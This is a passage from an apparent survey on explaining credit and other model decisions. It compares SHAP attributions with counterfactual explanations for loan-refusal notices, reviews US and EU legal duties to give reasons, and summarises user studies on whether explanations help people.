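The paper's headline figure of 3.5 times fewer edits is 14 divided by 4. It compares Aumann-SHAP with ordering the pixels by how much they change, a method that doesn't use the network. Compared with equal splitting, Aumann-SHAP needs one fewer edit at 50% and the same number at 90%. The test uses a single pair of images, and the program estimates the Shapley values from random orders, so a difference of one edit could be due to chance.

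The comparison with pixel size mainly shows that querying the model helps identify which pixels matter. Aumann-SHAP does this by copying pixels between the same two images and recording the same probability that the test later measures, so it closely matches the task. *Integrated Gradients* would have been a more demanding competitor, since it can be applied to this network and Aumann-SHAP approximates it. Another would have been a greedy search that, at each step, tries every remaining pixel and keeps the one that raises the probability most. The greedy search would need 430 queries to the network to choose four edits, compared with roughly 218,000 for 200 random orders of the 1,090 pixel steps.

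## Refused loans: audits and legal duties

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must state its reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the statement to be specific and to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Telling an applicant that their credit score was too low isn't enough. The notice usually lists up to four factors, and a lender with a complex model needs some method for choosing them.

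### From scores to principal reasons

Regulation B does not define a principal reason, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, as described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

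The interpretation gives two example methods for scoring systems and allows others. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. The other uses the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 60 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
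|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| Use of existing credit | 15 | 30 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 75 | 30 | 61 | 16 |

The first reason on the notice would be the use of existing credit under one method and the length of credit history under the other. Because the points here add up, the shortfalls are Shapley values with the comparison group as the reference set. The interpretation dates from 1985, so lenders had to choose a reference set long before SHAP existed. The group of applicants who only just passed resembles the reference set of CF-SHAP, except that every applicant is compared with the same group.

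Models with interactions between features need a more general method. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), adapts Baseline Shapley to this task. Baseline Shapley is SHAP with a single reference point (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). Nair and colleagues group related features into factors that a lender can name in a letter, use an approved profile as the reference point and report the factors with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

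If the approved profile is the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, the calculation is CF-SHAP with one counterfactual. Nair and colleagues instead used a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature in their illustration. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near the boundary suits the notice better, because it compares applicants with the standard they failed to meet.

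Even with a good reference point, a notice based on the Shapley ranking can leave out the most useful correction. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4.

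Suppose this applicant's score is 3.5 above the threshold. Correcting the record of credit use would be enough for approval, but the applicant would have to correct both of the listed factors to get the same result. If the lender had recorded their credit use wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes no effect to either.

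Grouping features also affects the reasons given for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. For example, if a card balance, a credit limit and a short history add 6 to the score only when all three occur together, each gets a value of 2. If the lender treats balance and limit as one factor, that factor gets 3, not the 4 they had in total. A separate factor worth 3.5 would then move from second place to first. Grouping can also make the reason vague, since a large value for "revolving credit" doesn't show the applicant whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

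### The hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat both kinds of explanation as ways of highlighting a few features and withholding the rest. In their account, principal reasons justify a decision by telling applicants what counted against them, while counterfactuals advise applicants on how to obtain a different decision. An applicant who receives only the advice may never learn about a factor that counted heavily against them but would be hard to change.

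They argue that both kinds of explanation depend on four assumptions that often fail.

The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times their years in their current job, and requires a total of 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for one year scores 55. They need $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If they raise their income by moving to a job that pays $8,000 more, their time in the job falls to zero and their total falls to 53. If they stay for three months and get a $2,500 raise, they reach 60. Causal models like those Karimi and colleagues use can represent such side effects, but the lender would have to know which action the applicant will take.

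A second assumption is that training data can provide a common scale for different features. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, and another's might make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant to either lender would need $7,500 more income or one more year in their job. On the first lender's scale, the extra income counts as 1.5 years, so the nearest counterfactual is to wait a year. On the second, it counts as 0.75 years, so the nearest counterfactual is to earn more. Neither scale measures how hard the changes are for this person. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure the money, effort or time each change would take, but these differ between people and lenders rarely know them.

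Explanations also assume that the features matter only for the decision in question. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance has good reason to ignore advice to stay in the old one. An applicant who follows advice about debt, but isn't told that the model uses length of employment, may change jobs and be refused again.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same while the applicant acts on the explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model changes. The model's score should also move in only one direction as a feature increases. If the model scores people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, an applicant told only "length of employment" can't tell whether more or less time in the job would help. Lenders also usually set interest rates rather than just approving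 or refusing loans, so a counterfactual may lead to an expensive loan without showing the applicant how to get a lower rate.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that these problems give lenders a new kind of power. A lender could recommend whichever change leads to the most profitable interest rate. To give advice that suits each applicant, it would need to collect much more information about their lives, which would reduce their privacy. Offering many counterfactuals leaves the choice to the applicant, but enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

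### The responsiveness score

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often a list of important features includes one that could change the decision. For an applicant x and a feature j, let R_j(x) be the set of inputs the applicant can reach by changing j. It includes unavoidable side effects, such as growing older while building up a longer account history. In the notation used so far, where F = 0 means approval, the responsiveness score is

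$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbb{1}\bigl[F(x')=0\bigr]$$

This is the share of feasible changes to the feature that lead to approval. It is 0 if no feasible change exists. When a feature has too many possible values to list, a program estimates the share from a random sample.

In their example, a refused applicant has three loans, no guarantor and an age of 24:

| Feature | Feasible values | Values that obtain approval | Responsiveness |
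|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans, now 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor, now none | Has a guarantor | Has a guarantor | 1 |
| Age, now 24 | None | None | 0 |

The model approves this applicant with two loans or none, but refuses them with one. A notice that listed only the number of loans could lead them to repay two loans and still be refused. Finding a guarantor always works, so it comes first.

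The score resembles the necessity measure of Mothilal and colleagues, which also changes one feature at a time, but it counts only changes a person could make. It does not measure how easy those changes are. For example, an applicant might earn £30,000 and need £45,000 to be approved. If the feasible range ends at £60,000, half of the possible raises are large enough, so income scores ½. If the range ends at £330,000, income scores 0.95, although a raise to £45,000 is no easier to get. Cheon and colleagues describe a variant that takes difficulty into account, but someone has to specify how difficult each change is.

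### What the audit found

They trained three types of model on three public datasets: HELOC (5,842 applicants after cleaning), German Credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268 borrowers). For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They called a feature responsive if changing it alone could get the applicant approved. All figures in the table are percentages of refused applicants.

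| Data and model | One change is enough | Several needed | No route | No responsive feature in SHAP's list | No responsive feature in LIME's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.7 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 | 82.3 | 93.2 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
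| German Credit, random forest | 48.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

Depending on the data and model, between 7% and 75% of refused applicants could not have gained approval by changing any single feature. No list could have included a responsive feature for them, so the last two columns reflect both limits of the model and failures of the explanation.

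Looking only at refused applicants who had a single-feature route to approval separates the two. With logistic regression on HELOC, 41.0% of refused applicants had such a route. SHAP listed a responsive feature for 22.7% of all refused applicants, which is about 55% of those with a route. LIME listed one for about 18% of those with a route. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP listed one for 73% to 79% of this group, and on German Credit with logistic regression, for none.

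Part of the problem on German Credit is that Cheon and colleagues treat 27 of its 36 features as unchangeable. When they removed these features before choosing the top four, the share of SHAP lists without a responsive feature fell from 100% to 65.1% for logistic regression. On HELOC, the share fell only from 77.3% to 70.3%. Many features that people can change in principle still had no effect on the decision when changed alone. Cheon and colleagues did not test CF-SHAP, which had mixed results on HELOC when only one feature could change.

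These figures depend on what counts as a feasible change. Cheon and colleagues call their constraints indisputable, but on German Credit they treat the size and length of the loan as fixed. Applicants can often ask for a smaller loan, so some people counted as having "no route" may have one. The figures are too optimistic for other applicants, because the audit assumes they can make any change the constraints allow.

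The responsiveness score also misses joint changes. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, with the applicant 3.5 above the threshold, missed payments and inquiries would each have a responsiveness of 0, even if the applicant could get the loan by correcting both. In the audit, between 6.6% and 37.0% of refused applicants needed to change several features together. If every feature scores 0, the score alone can't show whether the applicant needs a joint change or has no way to get the loan. A counterfactual search that can change several features at once would distinguish the two cases.

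Cheon and colleagues suggest giving lists of features only to applicants who have a single-feature route. On HELOC with logistic regression, the 59% without one would get no list. This avoids false hope, but a US lender could not use it as its whole notice procedure, because the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on whether the applicant can act on them. Applicants may also need to know about a feature they can't change. For example, someone whom a model refused because of their age may be able to challenge the decision.

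Another test used Give Me Some Credit with its original numerical values instead of broad bands. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of the 23,459 refused applicants. Income was responsive in about a fifth of those cases, and in some of them only a lower income would have led to approval. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved. Another, using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Barocas and colleagues had mentioned advice to earn less as a hypothetical, but thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a relationship or be allowed to.

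This is a good reason not to read the percentages as error rates for actual refusal letters. Cheon and colleagues trained research models on public credit data, some of it decades old, and did not examine any lender's live system. A lender can train its model so that a higher income never counts against an applicant, which would remove the strangest cases. The audit shows that SHAP and LIME can fail to list a useful feature when one exists, even with a simple logistic regression. Measuring how often this happens in practice would require access to lenders' models and notices.

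### What US law requires now

Lenders still have to give specific and accurate principal reasons for refusing a loan, whatever model they use, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on applying this duty to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that the duty applies in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Its second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders who choose reasons from the bureau's sample checklist even when none of them accurately describes the refusal. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first circular to 12 May 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the bureau withdrew both that year. The withdrawals did not change the statute, the regulation or the official interpretation.

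The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. According to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even without discriminatory intent. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

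An attribution can meet the duty if it describes the model accurately. The official interpretation does not prescribe a method, and its examples are effectively attributions, though it doesn't use that term. But a lender should be careful with conditional Shapley values, which can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. For scoring systems, the interpretation limits the reasons to factors the lender actually scored. Deciding which factors are "principal" is also difficult, since their ranking can change with the reference point.

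Basing a notice on a counterfactual alone is riskier. In the earlier loan example, where the risk score is 4a + b, the nearest counterfactual for the applicant (0, 5) lowers only a. The applicant's score is high because of b, so a notice that left out b would probably omit a principal reason. But Congress also wanted notices to teach applicants where they fell short, and Barocas and colleagues note that some scholars think counterfactuals would serve that purpose. A lender could add a counterfactual to the list of reasons, though the regulation doesn't require it.

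### What EU law requires now

European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions. The EU Court of Justice settled much of that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

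A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

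The Court added that a company might meet this standard by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the Court offered it as a possibility, left the assessment to the national court, and did not require any particular technical method. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This review partly addresses the concern that useful explanations would expose the model.

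An attribution alone would probably not provide the kind of information the Court described. The impossibility theorems show that a feature's Shapley value need not reveal what would happen if the feature changed. A single counterfactual may leave out data that strongly affected the result, and people need to know which data a company used before they can correct errors or contest the decision. The safest response would combine several counterfactuals with a plain account of the data used and how they affected the result. An attribution could help with that account if the company explained the attribution's reference point in terms the person could understand.

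Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

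The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is among the remedies, in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement doesn't clearly extend to it. On the more cautious reading, lenders have had to answer requests under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that the right has little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

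The lender has to say whether the score determined the decision or was one of several considerations, because neither an attribution nor a counterfactual can explain the system's role in the procedure. If a loan officer overruled the score, for example, both would describe a model whose output did not determine the decision. A short list of the most important factors fits the "main elements of the decision" more naturally, and an attribution can supply it for the part of the decision that came from the model. Article 86 does not mention the changes that would have led to approval, so a counterfactual would be useful but probably not sufficient.

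## Studies with people

An explanation can describe a model accurately, and even satisfy a legal duty, without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have to test explanations with users to find out whether they help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods included any such test.

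Experiments can measure at least four outcomes. After seeing explanations of a lending model's decisions, a participant might predict its next decision, choose a change that would get an applicant approved, rely on the model only when it is right, or feel satisfied and fairly treated. Success on one doesn't imply success on the others. For example, someone who follows every recommendation of a good model will make good decisions even without understanding it.

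### Predicting the model's decision

Röber and colleagues ran their experiment in 2025 with 236 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Each worker saw one of four formats: no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's valuation by 50,000. Röber and colleagues call this a within-subjects design in their abstract, but according to their methods section each participant saw only one format.

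Participants first saw 20 houses with explanations, then estimated what the model would predict for 20 more. After each estimate, they saw the model's prediction and its explanation. The four groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that either SHAP or counterfactuals helped people learn to predict the model's output.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested whether counterfactual examples help people who already have attributions. Their 46 participants had technical backgrounds. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about features such as the crime rate.

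Participants studied three homes with SHAP or LIME explanations, then predicted the model's output for two others, both of which the model misclassified. They then saw explanations of counterfactual and misclassified examples near the decision boundary and answered again.

| Explanation | Answers in each round | Correct before the extra examples | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 44 | 15 (34%) | 23 (52%) |
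| LIME | 48 | 20 (42%) | 31 (65%) |

The first SHAP result is about what random guessing among three classes would give. Many SHAP users identified the home's true price class but did not realise that the model would get it wrong. The improvement suggests that examples near the boundary help. However, participants answered questions about the same two homes both times, and no group repeated the questions without seeing new examples, so practice could explain some of the gain. Participants also saw the counterfactual and misclassified examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

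Other experiments compare counterfactuals with causal explanations, which name a feature as the reason for a decision. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), a study with 127 volunteers, counterfactuals led to more accurate predictions than descriptions with no explanation, but not more accurate ones than causal explanations.

Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, made the same comparison in four experiments with 731 participants in total. The decisions concerned either drinking and driving or the less familiar subject of chemical safety. A causal explanation might be that a driver was under the limit because of a full stomach, and the counterfactual that the same driver would have been over the limit on an empty one. Counterfactuals again did not improve participants' predictions of the system's decisions more than causal explanations did, but they helped more when participants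 made the decisions themselves.

These results are only indirectly relevant to SHAP. A causal explanation names a feature, as the top entry in an attribution does, but it gives no numbers and doesn't compare features.

### Relying on the model at the right times

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023), Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai asked 559 Mechanical Turk workers to judge how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each participant rated 30 real defendants from 0 to 10. One group saw only the defendant's profile, another also saw a model's risk score, and four groups saw the score with an explanation.

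Two of the explanations used SHAP without showing participants the Shapley values. One listed the features that raised or lowered the risk, ordered by the size of their effect, and the other showed only the feature with the largest effect in each direction. The remaining two explanations each showed three counterfactuals from DiCE, which could change any of the model's six features in one explanation and only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge in the other.

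Ibrahim and colleagues scored accuracy as one minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They then measured how far each group moved from the accuracy of unaided participants towards that of the model:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{S_{\text{group}}-S_{\text{unaided}}}{S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{unaided}}}$$

| What participants saw besides the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
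| Risk score only | 0.56 |
| Score and full SHAP lists | 0.54 |
| Score and top SHAP features | 0.47 |
| Score and counterfactuals, any feature | 0.45 |
| Score and counterfactuals, three features | 0.38 |

Every group did better than unaided participants, but no explanation significantly improved on the score alone. When the model's score was a false positive or false negative, however, participants who saw counterfactuals that could change any feature were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the score. Their overall gain was no higher, so they probably did worse when the model was right. They may simply have followed the model less, whether it was right or wrong.

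Ibrahim and colleagues also compared participants' opinions of the model with its actual performance on the defendants they had seen. Opinions of its accuracy matched its performance only in the group with unrestricted counterfactuals, and opinions of its fairness did so only in the group with full SHAP lists. They conclude that the two kinds of explanation serve different goals, but the evidence is weak. Apart from one measure on which all five groups succeeded, these were the only two successes in 20 tests, and about one test in 20 would reach the 5% significance threshold by chance.

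In the house-price experiment, participants given interval counterfactuals estimated the true price more accurately than those given no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The estimated improvements for SHAP (0.10) and single counterfactuals (0.12) were not significant. Röber and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of understanding, but participants also saw the model's prediction, so they could have done better by copying it.

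They then let participants choose, for each of 30 houses, whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations. The estimated effect was very large, 3.99 in log odds, perhaps because many participants chose the same option almost every time. SHAP and single counterfactuals had no significant effect. Intervals also had no significant effect when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

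Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other types, but they found no significant differences between the explanation types. If one group differs significantly from the control group and another doesn't, the two may still not differ from each other. The experiment also used a single model of fixed quality, so it can show that people relied on the model more, but not whether they would have stopped relying on a worse one.

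Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used a design better suited to that question. In each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others. The explanation groups saw feature importance, feature contributions (the closest of the four to SHAP), similar examples or counterfactuals. In one task, 782 participants predicted reoffending, and in the other, 561 predicted the tree species in a forest. The effects differed greatly between the tasks. On the forest task, where people knew little about the subject, many of the explanations improved neither their understanding of the model nor how well their trust matched its reliability.

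Participants may also respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter therefore included a placebo explanation in the large experiment they report in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020). They found that feature attributions gave people only a marginal benefit and sometimes led to worse decisions. A placebo would be just as useful in tests of counterfactuals, because their familiar "if" sentences can sound convincing regardless of their content.

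### Satisfaction and fair treatment

People often prefer one explanation over another even when it doesn't help them more. In *Features of Explainability*, participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones and trusted them more, but predicted no more accurately with them. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant relationship in any group between how useful people thought an explanation was and how well they predicted.

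Jalali and colleagues found a starker mismatch when they asked 20 participants which of two homes was harder to interpret. Fifteen named the first, but none of them had answered the questions about the second correctly. *GANterfactual* reported a similar gap with images. People who saw LIME explanations trusted the system about as much as people who saw counterfactual images, but had a significantly worse mental model of it.

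People do not always prefer counterfactuals. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations of a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. Each clinician saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule for each of five synthetic patients. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which is related to the Shapley value but is not SHAP. The first three measures below run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and the last column adjusts for factors such as the order of the explanations.

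| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Changes to the clinician's ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All four differences are significant but fairly small. After the last patient, clinicians rated each type of explanation in general, and the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. But their written comments favored attributions. Of the 24 comments about attributions, 15 were positive, compared with 4 of the 23 about counterfactuals. Even so, 18 clinicians wanted to see several types together, and 15 of them included counterfactuals.

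The ranking task favoured attributions because they came close to supplying an answer. Clinicians had to name the five features that best indicated a patient's risk. The attribution display showed at least five features with their importance, while the counterfactuals showed between three and five and did not rank them.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether people feel fairly treated, because the participants judged houses, drivers, defendants and patients, and none had received a decision about their own life. Someone who has been refused a loan may care much more than these participants did about whether the reasons are complete, or whether they can act on them. They might also share the complaint of one participant, who said that counterfactuals about defendants showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

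### Whether people treat a large attribution as advice

None of these experiments directly tested whether people read a large attribution as advice to change that feature. Brown and colleagues came closest, because their clinicians revised their views of which features mattered after seeing the attributions. This suggests that people infer that a feature matters for the patient because it matters in the model, which is not the same as acting on that belief.

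In medicine that further step could be dangerous. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the amount of oxygen delivered to a patient has a large positive attribution, and the counterfactual lowers the amount. Giving less oxygen might lower the predicted risk, but a patient who needs the oxygen could get worse. Neither explanation is treatment advice, but the counterfactual is probably easier to mistake for advice because it describes a change.

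A direct test could use the earlier loan model, which has a risk score of 4a + b and refuses applicants who score above 2. For the applicants (0, 5) and (1.25, 0), the smallest change that reverses the refusal lowers a, but SHAP assigns all the attribution to b for the first and to a for the second. Participants would see the attributions and choose which feature to change. People who treat a large attribution as advice would choose b for the first applicant and a for the second, so they would miss the smallest change only for the first.

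The comparison with counterfactuals would need more care, because a counterfactual already contains a correct answer. A fairer task would rule out that answer and ask for another. A participant who knows only that lowering a by 0.75 would work may not know how far b would have to fall instead. Upadhyay (2025) addresses this practical use of explanations and warns in the title that counterfactuals may not be the best approach to recourse.

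### Why usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness

An experiment with people tests a combination of a method, a display and a task. Jalali and colleagues found that people misread SHAP charts because the scale varied, so a feature with a small effect could have a long bar. A fixed scale might have improved participants' answers without changing any Shapley value. *CX-ToM* reports that a counterfactual method produced more justified trust and satisfaction than SHAP did for an image classifier, but this comparison has a similar limitation. It also included only 12 people who saw the SHAP explanations, all recruited for an additional study.

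Randomized experiments with enough participants can show which explanation display helps a certain group of people with a certain task. A lender could use one to decide whether its notices should include a counterfactual. The result wouldn't show which explanation describes the model more accurately, because people can misuse an accurate explanation or succeed at the task with a false one.

The earlier pair of lenders, one using only income and the other only savings, shows how people can predict a model's decisions correctly from a false explanation. Suppose researchers tell participants that the savings model uses income, then test them only on applicants whose income and savings are equal. The participants can still predict every decision correctly. They may also trust the explanation and find it satisfying, especially if they already believe that income should matter. To find the error,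 someone has to test the model on applicants whose income and savings differ and see which feature changes the decision.
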